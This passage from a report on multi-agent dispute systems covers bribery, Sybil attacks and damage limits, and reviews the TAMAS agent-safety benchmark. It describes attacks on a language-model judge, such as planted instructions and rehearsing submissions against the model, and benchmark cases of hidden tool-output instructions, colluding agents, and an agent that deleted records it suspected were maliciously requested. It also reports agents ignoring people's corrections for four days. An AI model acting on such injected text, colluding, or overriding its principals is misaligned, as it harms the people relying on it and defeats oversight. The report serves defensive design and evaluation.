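A trusted reviewer offers better protection. In the system that Liu and colleagues propose, anyone can post a bond to send a suspicious ruling to a reviewer. The reviewer can take the deposits of voters who backed a wrong answer and use them to compensate the victims. If a reviewer overturned a unanimous ruling for the dairy, the dairy would lose the case and owe €26 to each of the seven jurors. But someone has to choose the reviewer, who could be bribed too, and the reviewer can't prove that jurors were wrong about a question like the suit.

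### Making each appeal larger

An attacker may also pay ordinary bribes, which jurors receive whatever the result. Appeals to successively larger panels make these bribes more expensive, because the attacker needs a majority on every panel for as long as the victim keeps appealing. In Schuh's hypothetical dispute over $2,000, if each unit of collateral is worth a dollar, jurors earn a $5 fee and forfeit $200 if the final ruling goes against them, so a bribe has to be worth at least $205 to each juror.

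| Appeals | Jurors to bribe in total | Minimum cost to the attacker | Victim's payment for the latest appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | $410 | none |
| One | 6 | $1,230 | $75 |
| Two | 14 | $2,870 | $155 |
| Three | 30 | $6,150 | $315 |

The attacker profits if the victim gives up after one appeal but loses money if the victim appeals twice. The victim gets nearly half of each payment back when the dispute ends, but it must have the money available.

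The attacker can also pay the victim not to appeal. Suppose the bakery thinks it has a 60% chance of recovering the $2,000 on appeal. Accepting $1,200 is then slightly better than appealing, because an appeal has fees. The attacker has spent $410 on the first panel, so it still makes $390. Schuh acknowledges that his system can't prevent such deals.

Appeals to larger and larger panels work less well against P+epsilon. The dairy's agent has to extend its promise to each larger panel, so it needs to lock up more money, but it still pays nothing if the attack succeeds.

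### Jurors who don't read the evidence

A jury can also reach a bad ruling without being bribed. Jurors who are paid for matching the majority only have to guess how the others will vote. According to Schuh's own analysis, a juror earns the most by voting for the side it expects to win in the end.

Suppose a juror has a 75% chance of matching the majority if it guesses and a 90% chance if it studies the evidence. With a €5 reward and a €20 penalty, studying is worth

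0.15 × (€5 + €20) = €3.75

If studying the evidence takes €4 worth of the juror's time, guessing pays better. A penalty of €40 would raise the value of studying to €6.75, but it would also make jurors more afraid to cast an unpopular vote. Studying is worth less when the other jurors are also guessing, because the evidence is then a poor guide to their votes.

Lazy jurors need a cue to follow, and an attacker can try to control it. UMA.rocks, the group that fired the committee member, cast 8% of votes in recent disputes, and Mint reports that some traders treat its choice as a sign of how the whole vote will go. If other voters do the same, an attacker who captured its committee would gain far more than 8% of the votes. Token holders also discuss disputes openly on Discord before voting, so sealing the votes doesn't make their opinions independent.

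A large majority is therefore not strong evidence that a ruling is right. In one earlier dispute, nearly all of UMA's voters decided that Donald Trump's son Barron had probably not been involved in a cryptocurrency, but Polymarket said they were wrong, according to CoinDesk's *Uma Protocol*.

One remedy is to pay jurors more for questions that take longer to check, although pay alone can't ensure that a juror reads anything. Liu and colleagues simulated this remedy on past Polymarket disputes. For 99% of the markets their system accepted, the extra rewards were at most about $120 per market under their main assumptions, and below $500 when checking was expensive.

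Schuh's system also rewards jurors whose dissent is upheld on appeal. If two of three jurors vote for the wrong side and an appeal overturns them, the third collects the whole $15 in fees from that panel. This encourages careful reading if jurors expect an appeal, but voting with the expected majority remains safer if appeals are rare.

Another option is to mix in old cases with known answers and remove jurors who often get them wrong. The test cases have to look like real ones, and the system has to pay jurors for deciding them too.

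### Winning by delay

A party that expects to lose can still gain from a late ruling. Suppose the bakery and the dairy are disputing a truck. The dairy can use it until the case ends, which is worth €20 a day. Each challenge costs the dairy a €50 bond and delays the ruling by four days. The dairy gains €80 − €50 = €30 from each challenge, even though it loses every time.

If the bond doubles with each challenge, the second costs €100 and is no longer profitable. But the doubling also makes it more expensive for an honest party to challenge a second wrong ruling. A fixed limit on challenges lets an attacker use them up on deliberately poor arguments before anyone makes a good one. The simplest remedy is to take the truck away from the dairy until the ruling, though the truck then stands idle.

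Jurors can also block a ruling by staying silent. In Schuh's system, at least two-thirds of the jurors must open their sealed votes. If they don't, the system draws a new panel, and after three failed attempts it refunds the fees and gives no ruling. Two silent jurors can make a panel of three fail. An attacker would forfeit at least $1,200 in deposits over three failures, which might be worthwhile if having no ruling leaves it with $2,000. But random selection makes this difficult. Even an attacker with 60% of the deposits would get at least two seats on all three panels only about 27% of the time. Firms can also reduce the motive by agreeing on a default that favours neither side, such as splitting the money.

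A richer party can try to exhaust its opponent's funds. Suppose both sides must pay the jurors' fees for every appeal, and a side that can't pay loses. The first two appeals cost each side €35 and €75. If the bakery has only €100, the dairy can win by appealing twice, however weak its case. Requiring the appellant to pay for both sides prevents this, but a poor party that loses the first ruling may then be unable to appeal. Outside funders could lend it the money for a share of any award if they think it will win, but they have little reason to do so in a dispute over a few trays of bread.

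An attacker could also keep a reply from arriving in time. It might flood a blockchain with transactions that pay higher fees, or control the computer that forwards the bakery's messages. When silence counts as agreement, a false claim becomes final if the attacker blocks the bakery's challenge until the response window closes. If blocking costs €40 an hour, the attack would cost €80 with a two-hour window, far less than the €300 in dispute, but €1,920 with a two-day window.

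The longer window delays every honest claim by almost two days. Letting anyone challenge on the bakery's behalf also helps, because the attacker then has to block everyone. A party can get a similar advantage without blocking anything, by submitting a misleading document a minute before the evidence deadline. The other side should get extra time to answer late evidence, with a limit so the exchange can't go on forever.

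### Who can afford a bond

Larger bonds discourage false claims and repeated challenges, but they wouldn't have changed the minerals vote. Whoever challenged the premature "yes" lost, and would have lost more money with a larger bond. When voters are unreliable, larger bonds discourage the honest challengers the system depends on.

Bonds also exclude parties who can't afford them. If the bond is €500 and the bakery has €100, it can't challenge the dairy's false claim even with complete proof. Someone with the money may step in for the reward, but only if the case is easy to check. Pooling contributions works when a claim harms many people, but few strangers will contribute to the bakery's case.

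Vague rules make large bonds riskier for honest newcomers. Two proposers lost a combined $32,250 in the dispute that led to the new racing rules, according to Polymarket Guide's *Securing the Oracle*. Users expected proposers to wait until the data was final, but this wasn't in the market's written rules.

One compromise is to require a smaller bond from challengers than from claimants, and raise it only for challengers who have repeatedly lost. The smaller bond lets in more weak challenges, and an attacker can return under a new name to get it again.

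### Misleading a judge that is a language model

An AI judge has no use for a bribe and can read all the evidence in seconds, so it avoids some of these problems. But it learns about the case from documents, many of which the parties supply. A party could insert instructions to the judge, imitate an official record, or bury an important fact under hundreds of irrelevant pages.

If the dairy knows which model will judge the case, it could also practise by running that model privately and rewriting its submission until it wins. It can't do this with a human jury. Practising is easier when the judge is consistent, because a submission that wins in rehearsal would probably win again at the hearing. Some of the models that Wen and colleagues tested nearly always repeated their answers.

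Adding judges or appealing to a larger panel doesn't help much if all the judges run on the same model, because a submission that misleads one will probably mislead the rest.

Wen and colleagues measured only agreement with UMA's rulings, so their results can't show whether AI judges would resist manipulation.

The system can guard against these weaknesses by choosing the judging model at random after the evidence closes, so a party doesn't know which one to practise on. It can use models from different companies, though these also make many of the same mistakes. A separate program can check signatures and fetch official records directly, so the judge doesn't have to trust a party's copy. These steps add cost, and an attacker can still practise on every model that might be chosen. An appeal to a person who reads the original documents gives the bakery a judge that the dairy couldn't rehearse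 against, but it brings back the fees, the waiting and the possibility of a bribe.

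## How can a system limit the damage when a mechanism fails?

Any mechanism the seven firms use can fail, including an appeal to a person, so they also need rules that limit the damage from a failure and help them recover. The first of these rules cover who may take part, because a group can't limit the share of liars in it if one party can pose as many members.

### Who may take part

In a Sybil attack, the brewery could register six extra agents and hold seven of thirteen votes. A group without a central authority might try to prevent this by making every newcomer prove that it has its own computer, but Douceur shows why such tests fail. The test could be a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute to solve and whose solution anyone can check immediately.

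- **Unequal computers.** If the brewery's computer is 20 times as powerful as the weakest member's, it can solve 20 puzzles in the time allowed and register 20 agents. A harder puzzle would shut out the weakest honest member.
- **Tests at different times.** If newcomers take the test on different days, one computer can pass it any number of times.
- **Vouching.** Suppose the group accepts anyone that two members vouch for. Once the brewery has two agents in the group, they can vouch for as many others as it likes.
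- **Uncoordinated vouching.** Suppose six honest members each run their own tests at different times. An attacker with one ordinary computer can pass the tests of two members under one name, the next two under a second name and the last two under a third. It then has three identities, each with two honest vouchers.

If each attacker can get three identities and each honest participant has one, a system that withstands lies from a third of its identities withstands them from only a seventh of its participants.

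A group may also depend on a central authority without noticing. Douceur gives the example of a storage system that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisation that assigns them. An unrelated proposal to add a privacy feature to internet addresses would have removed much of the protection this gave.

The seven firms could instead charge an entry fee, require a refundable deposit or ask for proof of identity. The table uses invented figures: a €50 fee, a €500 deposit held for a year at 5% interest, and €300 to set up a shell company.

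| Rule | Cost of six false agents | Cost to an honest newcomer | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | €300 | €50 | Newcomers need not say who they are |
| Deposit | €150 in lost interest, plus any deposits forfeited | €25 in lost interest, but it must have €500 | Newcomers need not say who they are |
| Proof of company registration | €1,800 | Almost nothing for a registered firm | Newcomers must reveal who they are |

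An attacker and an honest newcomer pay the same fee or deposit per agent. If control of the vote is worth €1,000 to the brewery, the fee has to be about €167 to deter it, and a small honest firm would have to pay that too. A deposit deters an attacker only if the group can prove an offence, and seven agents that vote the same way may not have broken any rule.

Requiring proof of identity burdens honest firms less than attackers, because honest firms already have an identity while an attacker has to create new ones. However, it excludes anyone without the required documents, and a careless or corrupt verifier could let in any number of false agents.

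It can also reveal less than the table suggests. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest certificates that confirm a single fact, such as "sufficient funds", without showing the account balance. A similar certificate could confirm that an applicant is a registered firm with no other agent in the group, though the verifier would still know who had joined.

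### One owner with many agents

If each agent may spend €300 a day without approval, the brewery can spend €3,000 a day by openly running ten agents. Limits on votes, complaints and free bookings have the same problem, so each limit has to apply to the principal's agents combined. If one person secretly owns both the brewery and the cannery, the identity check also has to detect that.

Damage is harder to limit when agents can create other agents. An agent with a €300 allowance could start five helpers with €300 each, unless their allowances come out of its own. Reid and colleagues recommend giving helpers narrower permissions than their creator, limiting how many can run at once, and shutting them down when the creator stops. A time limit stops any helpers that keep running after that.

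When an owner's agents share one allowance, a single faulty or hostile agent can use it up and stop the others from working. Each agent therefore needs its own limit within the total.

### A forged notice

In another invented example, the seven agents have chosen Tuesday. At five on Monday afternoon, the brewery's agent passes on a forged notice that the depot has cancelled Tuesday's deliveries. By half past five, all seven have signed for Thursday, the day the brewery wanted. The bakery's agent, which books the transport this week, cancels Tuesday's three trucks and starts hiring three for Thursday at €300 each.

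At half past six, someone at the dairy phones the depot and learns that Tuesday is still open. The milk won't keep until Thursday. The voting rule triggered no warning because all seven agents had agreed.

**Spending limits** reduce the loss. If the bakery's agent may spend €300 a day, it can hire one truck but needs approval for the other two. A limit of €300 per purchase would let it hire all three without approval.

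The brewery's agent had no permission to hire trucks, but it got the bakery's agent to do so. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. One remedy is for an agent to check that its own principal has authorised an action, and to check again just before acting. Reid and colleagues describe a company that lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiations. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

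### Finding out what happened

The firms can investigate a failure if they keep a tamper-evident record. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry alters every later fingerprint. If each firm keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint, nobody can rewrite the record unnoticed.

The record shows that the brewery's agent passed on the notice and that the depot never signed it, but not whether the agent forged it or was deceived by someone else's forgery.

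Recording where information came from can stop a mistake from spreading. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment, the AI Village, in which OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people kept telling them it wasn't real. A label showing who had made the file and from what source could have exposed the mistake.

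A shared record can also expose business secrets. The firms could record only the fingerprints of sensitive documents and reveal the documents if there is a dispute. But a dishonest firm could then claim to have lost any document that proves its guilt.

### Isolating a suspect agent

The group now suspends the brewery's agent, which can still submit evidence but can't sign decisions or spend money. The depot requires seven signatures, so a brewery employee has to sign in the agent's place.

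A hostile agent can use suspension against its rivals. The bakery's agent might accuse the dairy's agent just before both bid for a truck. False accusations can also break the voting rule. Suppose two liars in the group of seven get two honest agents suspended, leaving three honest agents and the liars. The liars can block every decision by staying silent if the quorum is four, but if it is three, they can sign for both days and get the honest agents to commit to different days.

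Requiring three accusers stops two liars from getting an agent suspended on their own, similar to how PBFT handles replacing a leader. The group could also demand proof that anyone can check, such as two contradictory signed messages. Both rules leave a suspect active for longer when the evidence is weak. A short suspension that ends automatically limits the harm from a mistake. Penalizing accusers for baseless complaints discourages abuse, but it also discourages honest agents that can't prove their suspicions.

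### When no new decision comes

The remaining agents want to return to Tuesday, but nobody at the brewery answers the phone. The firms and the depot have agreed that if there is no valid decision by eight, the depot will expect the firms on the last day it confirmed, which was Tuesday.

The right default depends on what happens if the default is wrong. Milk spoils, so delivering it on the last confirmed day is safer than doing nothing. If a payment is disputed, keeping the money where it is is safer. A truck that loses contact while reversing into the bay should stop, but one on a motorway should drive to a safe place first.

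An agent that likes the default still has a reason to stall. Alternating the default between Tuesday and Thursday would make stalling useful only every other week, but Thursday would be a bad default for the dairy.

### Cancelling and compensating

The bakery can still cancel the Thursday truck for free, because its agent hired it less than an hour ago and the hire firm allows two hours. A cancellation window helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, and the hire firm can't count on a booking until the window closes.

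An attacker could book every truck, cancel just before the two hours are up, and book them again, so that its rivals never get one. A cancellation fee or a limit on cancellations per principal makes this harder, but it also penalizes honest firms for their mistakes.

Cancelling the Thursday truck doesn't bring back the three Tuesday trucks. Two are still free, but another customer has taken the third. The firms therefore need a compensating action, a new action that offsets the effects of one they can't undo. They hire a replacement for €400, and if the brewery turns out to be responsible, they take the extra €100 from its deposit.

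It helps to plan remedies, such as refunds, before anything goes wrong. For example, each refund should have a unique number, so that repeating a request after a network failure doesn't pay it twice. Some harm has no adequate remedy. Reid and colleagues point out that if an agent sends confidential data to another firm, its owner can't undo that or control what the other firm's agent does with the data.

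Compensation can also give an agent a reason to cause a failure. If the dairy receives €500 for milk worth €400, it gains €100 by letting the milk spoil. Paying only for proven losses avoids this but takes longer, and a firm that kept no receipts may get nothing.

### Referring a case to a person

A human reviewer now has to decide whether the brewery was dishonest. The agents also refer other cases to this reviewer, such as purchases above their limits. If each case takes five minutes, a hostile agent that submits 200 doubtful requests adds 16 hours and 40 minutes of work. The reviewer may then get to an urgent case too late, or start approving requests without reading them.

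Reid and colleagues warn that reviewer fatigue can set in long before a visible failure. They suggest limiting each reviewer's workload and letting software handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse. If the queue still gets too long, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. They also suggest adding cases with known errors to the queue to measure how many each reviewer catches.

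A quota for each principal would stop the brewery from filling the queue by itself. Reviewing the cases with the largest potential losses first would help the dairy, but a hostile agent could exaggerate its own losses to jump ahead. The reviewer also needs the power to stop an agent or reverse its actions, and that power makes the reviewer worth bribing.

### Which firm can do what

The bakery can set its own agent's spending limit, but it can't make the brewery keep honest records. Reid and colleagues' framework classifies systems by who controls them. It distinguishes systems that one organisation controls entirely, systems that several organisations run under common rules, and open environments with no central authority. The seven firms form a system of the second kind, for which the framework divides controls among three levels.

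| Level | Examples | At the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Each organisation | Narrow permissions, human approval for large purchases | The bakery limits its agent to €300 a day |
| The agreement between them | Common definitions, incident reports, joint tests, dispute procedures | All seven firms must report a forged notice |
| Shared infrastructure | Identity checks, a common record, message formats, automatic pauses | The booking system rejects notices that the depot hasn't signed |

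Some controls have to be compulsory because a firm may profit from the problem they address. If two firms' agents learn to keep prices high, for example, neither has much reason to look for evidence of it. Reid and colleagues therefore want the agreement to require monitoring.

They also warn that cancellation periods and dispute procedures can undo an exploited deal only "at human speed". A manager may take an hour to review the first complaint, and an agent that makes one commitment every ten seconds makes 360 in that time. Faster protection has to be automatic. For example, a system can delay each deal before it takes effect, or pause truck bookings when there are unusually many. But an attacker could trigger the pause on purpose to keep others from booking. Reid and colleagues suggest hiding the exact trigger for limits on shared resources, but honest agents may then set it off by accident.

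A firm can also move into an open environment without intending to. If a customer starts using an agent to contact the dairy's sales agent, the dairy is dealing with a system that nobody in the group controls. Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent as potentially hostile. The dairy could restrict what its agent can do, or deal only with agents that follow a recognised standard.

The framework helps decide who has to act, but it doesn't show that the controls work. Reid and colleagues present the controls as measures that could help in principle and leave firms to choose among them. When they consulted businesses in mid-2026, few were deliberately connecting several agents, so there is little practical experience to draw on.

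### Testing the rules before an attack

The firms can test their rules by causing failures on purpose. They might cut off the dairy's agent during a vote, delay its messages by ten minutes or give two agents contradictory schedules. The test should show whether the group contains the fault, makes it worse or recovers. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents in an isolated copy of the system and making the tests gradually more realistic.

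A second kind of test adds a hostile agent. Testing each agent separately isn't enough, because the forged notice caused damage by passing from one agent to another. No firm can inspect all the others' agents, so the best test includes all seven. A firm that can't arrange this can build imitations of the other agents, but the results depend on how realistic the imitations are.

The hardest test uses attackers who know the defence. If spending is limited to €300 a day, an attacker who doesn't know the limit might try to spend €900 at once and fail, while one who knows it would spend €299 every day. Many published tests, including those of the trimming filter and of the debaters trained to resist persuasion, leave out informed attackers. A better test would let a team read the rules, look for the most profitable attack, and try again after each repair.

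Agents may also behave better when they expect to be watched. To check for this, Reid and colleagues suggest changing only what the prompt says about monitoring and comparing the results. Every test also needs many repeats, since a true failure rate of about 6% could still produce 50 runs without a failure.

### What TAMAS measured

Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) built *TAMAS*, a benchmark of 300 attacks and 100 harmless tasks for groups of agents. It covers news, education, finance, healthcare and law, and each field has its own group of four specialised agents. The agents can use mock tools, some of which simulate harmful actions such as deleting records.

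The researchers tested ten models, most of them in several set-ups. In one, an orchestrator assigned the work; in another, the agents took turns in a fixed order; and in a third, each agent chose who went next. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in the versions built with Microsoft's AutoGen software, as averages over the ten models calculated from the published results.

| Attack | Orchestrator | Fixed turns | Agents choose who is next |
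|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction added to the user's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| Request that claims to come from an authority | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Harmful instruction hidden in a tool's output | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One agent gives false or useless results | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Two agents contradict each other | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Two agents collude | 4% | 13% | 3% |

In one case, an agent recognised that a request to delete all quiz records might be malicious and deleted them anyway. So a system still needs permission limits that prevent such deletions, even if its agents can spot attacks.

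The table's low figures for collusion count an attack as successful only if both agents used their harmful tools. At least one agent used its harmful tools in 10% to 48% of cases, depending on the model and set-up, so the figures greatly understate the danger if one harmful action is enough to cause a loss.

Kavathekar and colleagues also tested an agent that relied only on persuasion, and it never succeeded. But a benchmark with a fixed set of attacks can miss what a better attacker would do, and the model trained to mislead debaters showed that persuasion can do harm.

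The overall safety score is also easy to misread, because a high score means a system did better than the others tested, not that it was safe. The score gives the most credit for refusing a harmful request at once and deducts the most when an attack succeeds. It also drops when an attack fails without a refusal. Judging from the published numbers, the score then puts each result on a scale from 0 for the worst system tested against that attack to 100 for the best. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, scored 91.5 in one set-up built with other software, CrewAI. Hidden instructions still succeeded there 30% of the time, and attacks by an agent giving false results succeeded 40% of the time.

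Llama also affects the comparison between CrewAI and AutoGen. Kavathekar and colleagues report that groups built with CrewAI were safer. Among the models tested in both, the orchestrated CrewAI groups averaged 37 and the AutoGen groups averaged 31. Without Llama, both averaged about 31.

Another language model judged the results of some attacks. Its judgments matched people's well overall, but less well for contradicting agents. The models tested are also old by late 2026, so the success rates may not apply to current models.

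TAMAS didn't test any defences, so it can't show how much the firms would gain from spending limits, suspensions or cancellation windows. To find out, they could run the same attacks on a copy of their own system with and without each control, then count the money lost, the deliveries missed, the hours needed to recover and the legitimate requests blocked by the control.
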